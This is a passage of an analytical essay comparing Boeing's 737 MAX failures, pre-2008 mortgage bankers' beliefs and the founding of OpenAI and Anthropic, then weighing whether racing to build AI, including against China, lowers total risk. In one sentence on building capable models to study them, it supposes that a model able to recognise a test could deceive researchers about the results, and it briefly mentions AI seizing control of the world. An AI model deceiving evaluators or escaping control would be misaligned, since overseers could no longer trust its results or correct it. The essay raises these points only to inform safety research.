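Boeing also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. Southwest later had 200 MAXs on order and options on another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing $391 million or more.

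The aim influenced how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, staff worried that calling it a new function might lead to more demanding certification and training, so they decided to present it as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checks the company's work on the FAA's behalf, agreed.

### What people at Boeing knew

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, though it acknowledged that no rule required Boeing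 to do so.

In March 2016 the programme's leaders gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was among those who approved the change. He told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond. If he was telling the truth, he was responsible for the decision but, much like the senior NASA officials, lacked information that his own organisation had been recording for years.

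Some Boeing employees asked the right questions. In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could mislead MCAS. In 2016, after a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, but said a pilot repeatedly countering the software might gradually push the aircraft far out of balance. This exchange resembles the discussions of O-ring damage, in which people described a hazard accurately but judged it acceptable.

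The FAA relied on the authorised representatives to report problems, but Boeing employed them, so they had particular reason to be cautious about objecting. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing deliberately concealed some things. In August 2017 it learned that a light meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet. It planned to fix the light in 2020, and it prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. In December 2017 the chief technical pilot boasted to a colleague about how much money he had saved Boeing by talking airlines out of simulator training.

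This is stronger evidence of deceit than the Commission found at NASA, but it does not prove that anyone expected a crash. A person can hide a system to avoid a training requirement while believing the training is unnecessary. After the first crash, Boeing still maintained that it had been right to leave MCAS out of the manual.

### The crashes and the FAA's estimate

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, but a third pilot in the cockpit had recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. That flight's captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

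In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The FAA's decision depended on how long the fix would take. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, one would happen every two years, and the chance of a crash in any five months would be about one in five. The risk would be lower at first because airlines had received only part of their orders, so officials may have expected to finish the repair before another crash. But even a one in five chance would have meant an expected loss of about 40 lives, and the FAA could have avoided that risk by grounding the aircraft.

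Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the Lion Air crash, killing all 157 people on board. Bad sensor data had again triggered MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for MAX pilots after all.

The FAA had estimated the number of deaths, so of everyone in the two cases, it most clearly foresaw them and still let the 737 MAX keep flying. But the estimate may not have reached the people who needed it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said a year later that he was not familiar with the details.

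### The legal outcome

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The department reopened the case against Boeing in 2024 after deciding that the company had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In May 2025 the two sides reached another agreement, worth about $1.1 billion, that required no guilty plea. The judge criticised it but dismissed the charge that November, over the objections of victims' families. The charge was fraud, so the case never settled whether Boeing's managers had been reckless with passengers' lives.

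### How much a rival explains

An organisation can evidently discount warnings, and fail to tell senior officials about them, without a rival to worry about. People at Boeing did this while competing with Airbus, but the shuttle's managers had done it decades earlier, and nobody mentioned a competitor in the testimony that the Commission quoted about the launch decision. The managers talked about the schedule, the launch rules and the data. The shuttle did have some competition, because Europe's Ariane rocket also launched commercial satellites.

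Competition from Airbus helps explain why Boeing chose to update an old aircraft, which was quicker, and why it cared so much about training costs, since airlines could buy the A320neo instead. It is a weaker explanation for Boeing's cost-cutting, because the company had plenty of money for testing even if competition left it short of time. In 2012, for example, Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work on testing the MAX's electronics, but between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends.

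Many employees blamed a change in culture that followed Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. In 2004 Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said he had meant to make Boeing run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He said this years before the MAX, although Boeing was already competing with Airbus.

The two cases are evidence against treating a race as a complete explanation. They cannot show how much of the pressure at Boeing came from its rival, because a government agency and a listed company differ in many other ways. An AI company that blames its competitors for a rushed release may also have made promises to customers or investors, or set itself a deadline. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would not necessarily remove those pressures.

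In the Armstrong model, a team without a competitor would take complete precautions. This result assumes that the team knows when it is cutting precautions. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center had convinced themselves that Challenger's seals would hold, so they did not think they were giving up any safety.

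## Mortgage bankers before 2008: a test of whether insiders believed their own assurances

The Rogers Commission had to infer what NASA's managers believed from letters, memos and testimony. Bankers who dealt in mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis left another kind of evidence in the homes they bought and sold for themselves. Their business helped fund a boom in American house prices, which doubled across 20 large metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%. The bankers may have known a crash was coming and taken the money anyway, or they may have believed prices would hold.

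The bankers worked in securitisation, in which a bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors the right to the borrowers' repayments. These rights are usually sold in slices, some of which take losses before others. A lender that sells its loans this way has less reason to check whether the borrowers can repay.

In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company takeovers, not mortgages, and he thought easy credit would dry up one day but had not done so yet. His remark is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that mortgage bankers knew the danger and carried on because their competitors did. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors that he could see no reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose a dollar on its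 mortgage contracts. The US government had to rescue the company thirteen months later. Cassano had a reason to reassure investors whatever he believed, so we can't tell from his statement whether he was sincere.

### What the bankers did with their own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used property records to study bankers' own home purchases. These purchases should show what bankers really expected prices to do, because a home is a large part of most families' wealth, even among well-paid bankers, and their bonuses don't reward them for buying one at the wrong time. Their shares in their employer are less informative, because people also keep those out of loyalty.

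The researchers drew names at random from the 1,760 people who had registered for the securitisation industry's main conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They drew extra names from the firms most closely associated with the crisis, and continued until they had 400 people who worked with mortgages and whose property they could trace. These were middle managers, typically vice presidents and managing directors, who priced and traded mortgage investments. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which bankers called such investments garbage, and those bankers were more often middle managers than chief executives.

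For comparison, Cheng and colleagues traced 400 stock analysts who worked for similar financial firms but did not cover housebuilders. The analysts also earned more in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages. The researchers also traced 400 lawyers outside property law, whom they matched to the managers by age and place of work.

A manager who was sure house prices would crash should have sold a home before the crash. One who expected a crash but could not tell when it would come, or did not want to uproot a family, should at least have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive house. The researchers paid less attention to first homes, because when people buy them depends more on their stage of life.

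The managers did neither. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without buying a replacement, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. They also bought 12.1 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. The gap in purchases between managers and analysts was highly statistically significant after adjustment for age and for how many people already had more than one home. The gap with the lawyers was not significant, and the gaps in 2004 and 2006 were smaller.

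House prices rose and fell much more in Los Angeles than in New York. In 2004 and 2005, the managers outbought the analysts by the widest margin in Southern California, where the bubble was most obvious and insiders might have been expected to be most careful. However, the Southern California comparison includes only 52 people.

The managers also lost money on their home trades. Cheng and colleagues estimated how each person's homes performed from 2000 to 2010, compared with keeping the ones they had at the start. The managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts on this measure. Managers whose firms sold mortgage investments did 6 points worse than those whose firms bought them. If the sellers had knowingly passed bad investments to ignorant buyers, we would expect the sellers to have done better with their own homes.

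### Other explanations for the purchases

The managers seem to have expected their high incomes to last. Their average income at the time of purchase rose by about $92,000, or 37%, during the boom. Managers who foresaw the crash might still have bought houses because they had so much money, but if they had known that their bonuses would soon disappear, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their pay. Instead, the average price they paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, much as it did for the analysts. In 2007 and 2008 they also sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, and managers who had lost their jobs were more likely to sell. This evidence is weaker than the record of purchases because the income figures come from mortgage applications and are incomplete.

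The managers also showed little sign of planning to leave their lenders with the loss if prices collapsed. A buyer can do this by putting down little money and then walking away, especially in states where the lender cannot easily pursue the buyer's other assets. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the price, as the other groups did, and showed no particular preference for those states. Some may have made separate bets against housing that property records would not reveal, but such bets were difficult and expensive to make, and someone who wanted to reduce his exposure to house prices could more easily have bought fewer houses.

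Cheng and colleagues concluded that the average manager showed little sign of having foreseen a general crash. They limited this conclusion to house prices as a whole because the managers were not themselves subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit who took out the riskiest loans. The distinction helps to reconcile the managers' purchases with the emails about garbage, because a banker could know that a loan was bad and still think it safe if he believed that house prices would keep rising. Suppose a borrower who cannot afford the repayments owes $200,000 on a house. He can sell it and repay the loan if it is now worth $240,000, but if it is worth $140,000, the lender stands to lose $60,000.

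That belief may have been motivated reasoning or an ordinary mistake. Cheng and colleagues cite Bénabou's model of contagious denial as one explanation, and the sellers' poor results fit the experiment in which debaters persuaded themselves of the side they had to argue. But optimists may have been more likely to go into selling mortgages. The researchers also accept that someone who weighed all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble.

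Better judgment may have been possible. In a preliminary draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers, who knew the housing market but did not work on Wall Street, did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. This comparison deserves less weight than the other results because the published article leaves it out of its main text.

### Executives who lost fortunes and still came out ahead

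The people who ran the banks also behaved as if they expected no crash. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, examined the chief executives of 95 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the typical chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth about eight times his annual pay. More than three-quarters reported selling no shares over the next two years. The average loss on shares across the whole group was $31.5 million, though the median was $5.1 million. The executives also lost heavily on their options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for financial contracts that would have protected the executives from a fall in the share price and found none.

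Banks whose chief executives stood to lose more from a fall in the share price did worse in the crisis. This is the opposite of what we would expect if bankers took excessive risks because they had too little of their own money invested in their banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that these executives took risks they mistakenly thought would benefit shareholders.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) argued in *The Wages of Failure* that such losses do not prove that pay played no part. They studied the top five executives at Bear Stearns, which sold itself to a rival in an emergency in March 2008, and at Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt that September. The shares held by Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, fell $931 million from their peak value. But the executives at both firms had been collecting bonuses and selling shares for years, and neither firm made them return a bonus after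 it collapsed. The figures below cover 2000 to 2008, in 2009 dollars, and exclude salaries.

| Top five executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Value of holdings at the start | $798 million | $601 million |
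| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) present the two studies as rival explanations of the crisis, but much of the apparent conflict comes from their different starting dates. Fahlenbrach and Stulz find that bank executives lost fortunes, measuring from the end of 2006, close to the peak. Bebchuk and colleagues find that executives made fortunes, adding up what they took out from 2000 onwards. Fuld lost heavily by the first measure but gained more than $200 million by the second.

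The studies agree that the executives did not foresee the collapse. Bebchuk and colleagues drew this conclusion because the executives kept shares they were free to sell. The timing of Fuld's sales also supports it. He received about $109 million from selling shares in 2006 but only half as much in 2007, when someone who expected a bankruptcy would have been selling as fast as he could.

Whether pay encouraged the risks is still disputed. An executive who collects bonuses in good years and keeps them after a disastrous one can gain from a strategy that usually pays off but may eventually ruin the bank, even if he does not know when the disaster will come. Bebchuk and colleagues showed that the executives had this incentive, but not that it influenced their decisions.

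An executive could also have kept his shares while knowing that the bank might fail. The two firms' share prices roughly quadrupled in the seven years to January 2007, a rise of about 22% a year. If he expected that growth to continue, he could have put the chance of total collapse at up to 18% a year and still expected to profit from keeping his shares. He might therefore have been reckless in the *Model Penal Code*'s sense even though he didn't sell. Insider-trading law and the fear of alarming investors gave him further reasons not to.

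The evidence from home purchases is less open to this objection because it includes people without inside knowledge. A house buyer in 2005 might also have thought a crash possible and gambled on further gains. But the managers bought more than the analysts did, so they probably did not see a danger the analysts had missed.

### Looking for similar evidence in AI companies

Private conduct that costs money is better evidence of belief than a public statement, as long as someone who believed the opposite would have acted differently. A banker who expected house prices to crash had good reason not to buy a second home. Researchers studying AI would want to test the warnings as well as the reassurances. They could look at whether people who predict catastrophe sell their shares, how much those people save and where they choose to live.

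Share sales are weak evidence of whether an AI company's employees expect a catastrophe that would destroy all wealth. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If she sold her shares in the company and bought government bonds, the bonds would be just as worthless to her in that catastrophe. The shares may be worth far more than the bonds if it doesn't happen, so she has the same reason to keep them as a colleague who expects no catastrophe. A sale wouldn't show that she was afraid either, because she might want to buy a house or avoid having all her money in one company.

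Savings are more promising, since someone who may not live to spend her money has a reason to spend it now. In this example the risk is equivalent to about 2.8% a year, which might reduce her saving only slightly. She would also have a reason to save less if she expected AI to make everybody rich, or to save more if she expected it to take her job. We couldn't tell from a low pension contribution which of these she believed.

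Moving somewhere remote and storing food would be evidence that someone feared a disaster some people could survive, such as an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of public order. It would offer no protection from an AI that had taken control of the whole world, so AI developers who fear that could still choose to stay in San Francisco, where the best-paid jobs are.

The method works better for narrower beliefs. If employees say their company will outlast its competitors, selling most of their shares at the first opportunity would count against their sincerity, unless they needed the money for something else. If they say a model is safe to trust with a customer's email and bank account, researchers could ask whether they let it use their own. As in the housing study, researchers would need a comparison group, such as software engineers of similar age and income who work for other companies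 in the same city. Otherwise they might mistake habits common among well-paid engineers for evidence of a belief about AI.

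## Founding a company to keep the technology out of worse hands

The founders of OpenAI left a more direct record of their reasoning than the mortgage bankers did. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company in 2024, and private emails from its early years became public in court filings and on OpenAI's blog. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The record is incomplete, since each side had reason to pick documents that helped its case and the founders also talked in person. But the emails leave little doubt that fear of another company was a main reason for starting OpenAI.

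### Google as the worse hands

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's founders had worried about the technology. One of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit and the staff would earn what a successful start-up pays.

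In the email, Altman made the replaceability argument and added the claim that a different builder would be better. He gave no evidence there for either claim, though he may have done so elsewhere. He promised that the project would support all regulation, but a month later he suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the project was under way, because he expected more people to support the letter then. That may have been good tactics, but someone who wished AI could be stopped would have had reason to try regulation first.

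In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier, he had told colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. American planners had treated Soviet missiles the same way. DeepMind was in fact ahead, unlike the German bomb project, but the emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule the world.

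The founders mostly feared that a tyrant would control AI, rather than that a careless developer would build it. Adding another developer makes it harder for any one company to dominate, but in the Armstrong model it usually makes a disaster more likely. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that the company should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI, but thought it should share everything for the time being, partly because this helped with recruitment.

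### Who would control OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money. Sutskever wanted to increase the number of training chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. When Musk circulated an article about China's plans for AI, Greg Brockman, another founder, replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company and eventually a government project.

The founders then negotiated over who would own the new company. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control, though he said his control would soon diminish. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he was asking for "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.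 Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed.

They wrote that they had let the prospect of making money in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk over control. People rarely describe their own motivated reasoning so plainly, especially at the time. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

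In April 2026, Altman made a similar point about the whole field, writing that the idea of "being the one to control AGI" makes people do crazy things, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* (2026).

Early in 2018 Musk proposed taking a majority stake or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The others refused, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and he left the board. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI.

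### The promise to help a rival

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter with an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Brockman had given the reason for such a promise in an email that January: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

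In the Armstrong model, companies that sincerely felt this way about each other would have no enmity and no reason to cut safety. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and the lawsuit experiment suggests that competitors judge such questions in their own favour. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. The company would therefore have to spend years hiring and raising money to win, then stop competing when someone else was about to win.

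Microsoft's investment in 2019 soon complicated the promise. According to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put the promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to keep it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied it existed, so Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this, and Tech Brew notes that the account draws on Amodei's own notes. Amodei later founded a competing company, so his version may be self-serving too.

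OpenAI still cited the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. *Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, omits the promise, although he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with other AGI developers on safety before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the clause was still in the charter on the company's website that June. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company (Gioino, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026).

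### Anthropic and the lawsuit

Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. Amodei had written privately that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". The company's public explanation, *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), was more general. It argued that nobody knew how to make very powerful AI reliably safe, that competition might lead companies to release untrustworthy systems, and that safety researchers needed to work with the largest models. Anthropic admitted that a company like itself could speed up AI progress, and said it had held back its first model, Claude, in 2022 for this reason. It also said that if safety turned out to be unachievable, it would try to prove this and raise the alarm.

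Altman used the argument against Google, and six years later some of his former colleagues used it against OpenAI. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, then started xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. None of these new companies displaced the ones their founders distrusted, so each added another competitor.

Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had broken an understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was no binding agreement and that advanced AI cost too much for a charity to develop. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, an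 advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026), she did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk said he would appeal.

### When a careful builder lowers the risk

The argument that a careful builder is better than a careless one is good if nobody can stop AI and some developers would take more care than others. In that case, a careful person who stays out prevents nothing and makes it more likely that a careless developer will build it first. If she enters and gets ahead, she can use her lead to protect other people. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic worked with cybersecurity companies to repair thousands of software flaws that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found.

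This table shows how to calculate whether entry lowers the total risk. "We" are a careful company deciding whether to enter, and the total is the average of our risk and the others' risk, weighted by each side's chance of winning. The figures are examples, not estimates of the real risk.

| Case | Chance that we win | Risk if we win | Risk if others win | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
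| We stay out | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |
| We enter and nobody speeds up | 30% | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| We enter and everybody hurries | 30% | 15% | 25% | 22% |
| The same, but we are likelier to win | 60% | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| The same as the third case, but we are far more careful | 30% | 5% | 25% | 19% |

In the second case, the total is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, so entry helps. In the third case, it is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 25% = 22%, so entry does harm, even though we are still much safer than the others.

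In general, entry helps if our chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the others' risk and ours, is larger than the amount by which we raise the others' risk. With a 30% chance of winning and a gap of 10 percentage points, entry helps only if we add less than 3 points to the others' risk, and in the third case we add 5.

Unless a new company is more likely than not to win the race, its effect on its competitors matters more than its own precautions. If competitors win 70% of the time, one extra percentage point of risk from them adds 0.7 points to the total risk, while one point less from the new company removes only 0.3. A founder who says "we are more careful" is therefore addressing the less important part of the total risk.

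The calculation leaves out Altman's and Musk's main worry, that a single winner might seize power. Someone who feared this might accept a higher risk of accident in exchange for having more companies. But this separate argument gives no reason to think the new company will be more careful.

### Why founders are poor judges of the inputs

OpenAI's founders disagreed about their chance of winning. In July 2017 Sutskever thought that with enough money they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Six months later Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. Both had access to the company's results. Musk was bargaining for control and Sutskever was asking for money, so each had a reason to hold the opinion he expressed.

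They were also too hopeful about their own safety work. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. More than seven years later, according to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Altman acknowledged that no one had yet solved the problem of making AI act as its makers intend. A founder who expects to solve safety in three years will greatly underestimate the risk from his own company, and nothing will correct him until the three years have passed.

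The effect on competitors is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on decisions that rivals make in private. OpenAI got an early hint on the day it announced itself in December 2015. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Higher pay does not in itself make AI more dangerous, but the episode showed that DeepMind would respond to a new competitor at once. A founder deciding whether to enter should have assumed that it would respond in its research as well.

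### The unilateralist's curse

Too many people would start AI companies even if every founder were unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the person who takes it is likely to be the one with the most favourable opinion of it, and the most favourable of several honest opinions is usually too favourable.

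For example, suppose that another AI company would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale, and that each potential founder's estimate of this value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly believing that the company would do good. If five people decide independently, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 58%, and with ten people it is 82%.

A potential founder can correct for this by asking how many others could have started such a company and chose not to. Bostrom and colleagues recommend giving weight to the judgment of the whole group before acting alone. This would not always mean holding back, because if the others merely lacked the money, their inaction is no evidence about whether the company would do good.

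AI founders' opinions are also not independent. A commenter on the published emails pointed out that Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him in 2015. When founders share the same sources, the most optimistic opinion emerges from fewer separate ones, but consulting the others is also less useful because they may all be making the same mistake. Fundraising probably strengthens the selection for optimism, since investors are more likely to back a founder who is confident of success.

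### Building a dangerous system in order to study it

The other reason for founding Anthropic was that safety researchers need the most capable models. The strongest version of this argument is that some dangers do not exist in weaker models. A model that cannot recognise a test cannot deceive researchers about the results, so they cannot use it to learn how to detect such deception. Universities can't afford to train the most capable models, and companies seldom let outsiders alter their best models or examine their inner workings. OpenAI wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and that safety needed to progress faster relative to capability.

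Studying dangerous abilities is a good reason for researchers to have access to powerful models, but it justifies building one only if they cannot get access another way. It is also a better reason to catch up with competitors than to overtake them. If a rival's model already has a dangerous ability, a second model with the same ability adds relatively little danger and gives researchers something to study. Researchers who build the first model with that ability create the danger themselves.

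A company that builds models in order to study them should devote much of its computing power to studying them. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. Researchers also believed that the company was keeping its best hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team the next year.

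### The race to the top

Amodei's further defence is what he calls a "race to the top". He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that a company can set an example that its competitors copy, because staff and customers come to expect the same of them. The company could then make AI safer even if it never won. In the worked example, this would lower the risk if others win, which matters more to the total. Suppose our entry hurries everyone and adds 5 points to each company's risk, but everyone then adopts safeguards that remove 3. The total would be 19%, slightly better than if we had stayed out.

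There is some evidence that rivals have copied Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The British government had been asking AI companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. Amodei also credits Anthropic with encouraging rivals to study the inner workings of their models. But OpenAI had already done such research under Chris Olah, who later led it at Anthropic.

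Hiring safety-minded people can also restrain a company. Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and some of OpenAI's early recruits turned down higher pay elsewhere. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's leaders once considered getting countries to bid against each other for its technology. Jack Clark, then its policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which each nation would feel endangered if it did not pay. Brockman says he was not serious. The company dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, and one former employee thought Altman worried more about losing staff than about a war between great powers.

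Critics reply that the safety-minded companies made everyone go faster. Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA but had not released it to the general public when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google announced a rival less than three months later. Anthropic had held Claude back but released it in March 2023, and a year later advertised a new version as better than OpenAI's best model. In the example, this hurry turns 17% into 22%, although nobody knows how many points it really added.

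Safety research also sped up AI development. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, developed a way to train models on people's judgments of the models' answers, partly to make AI do what people want. The method later helped make ChatGPT good enough to attract a mass market. Christiano argued in 2023 that it had only a small effect on the pace of AI, in part because others would soon have developed something similar. He may be right, but founders who use this argument to excuse their contribution to the race should discount their contribution to safety in the same way, since others might soon have developed those techniques too.

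## The argument that China must not get there first

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, and AI developers now also warn about a foreign government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

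He mainly meant China, and developers have used the argument for years. In 2017, Altman asked for billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI, warning American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But the argument is harder to dismiss than the founders' fear of other companies, because an American law could make Google, OpenAI and Anthropic slow down together but could not bind China.

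### Five premises

The full argument has five premises:

1. Whoever controls sufficiently advanced AI will have a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. China is trying to build it.
3. A Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one.
4. If American developers slowed down, China would take the lead.
5. Nobody could verify an agreement between the two countries to slow down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the first premise in 2024: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but explains the reasoning behind this premise. AI that could do most human work would speed up research and economic growth, and the country that controlled it could turn these gains into military superiority. If AI systems also built their own successors, a small lead could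 grow quickly.

Advocates can support the second premise by pointing to a 2017 plan in which China's government aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

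The third premise is plausible because dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI might replace them. Even *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which argues against racing, calls the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable.

American officials often assert the fourth premise. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that President Biden's order on AI had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. In spring 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. That September, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In Aschenbrenner's version, a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe.

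The fifth premise is plausible because governments cannot easily tell what a rival's AI can do, whereas they can count its missiles. A country might break an agreement by training a powerful model in secret and, if the first premise is right, might then dominate the countries that complied.

None of the five premises concerns how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe also has to believe that racing is less dangerous than letting China win. Suppose racing lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 30 percentage points but raises the chance of losing control of AI by 10 points. Racing then makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be more than a third as bad as losing control. Arthur Compton, who preferred Nazi slavery to a risk of ending mankind, would probably have refused to race on those odds.

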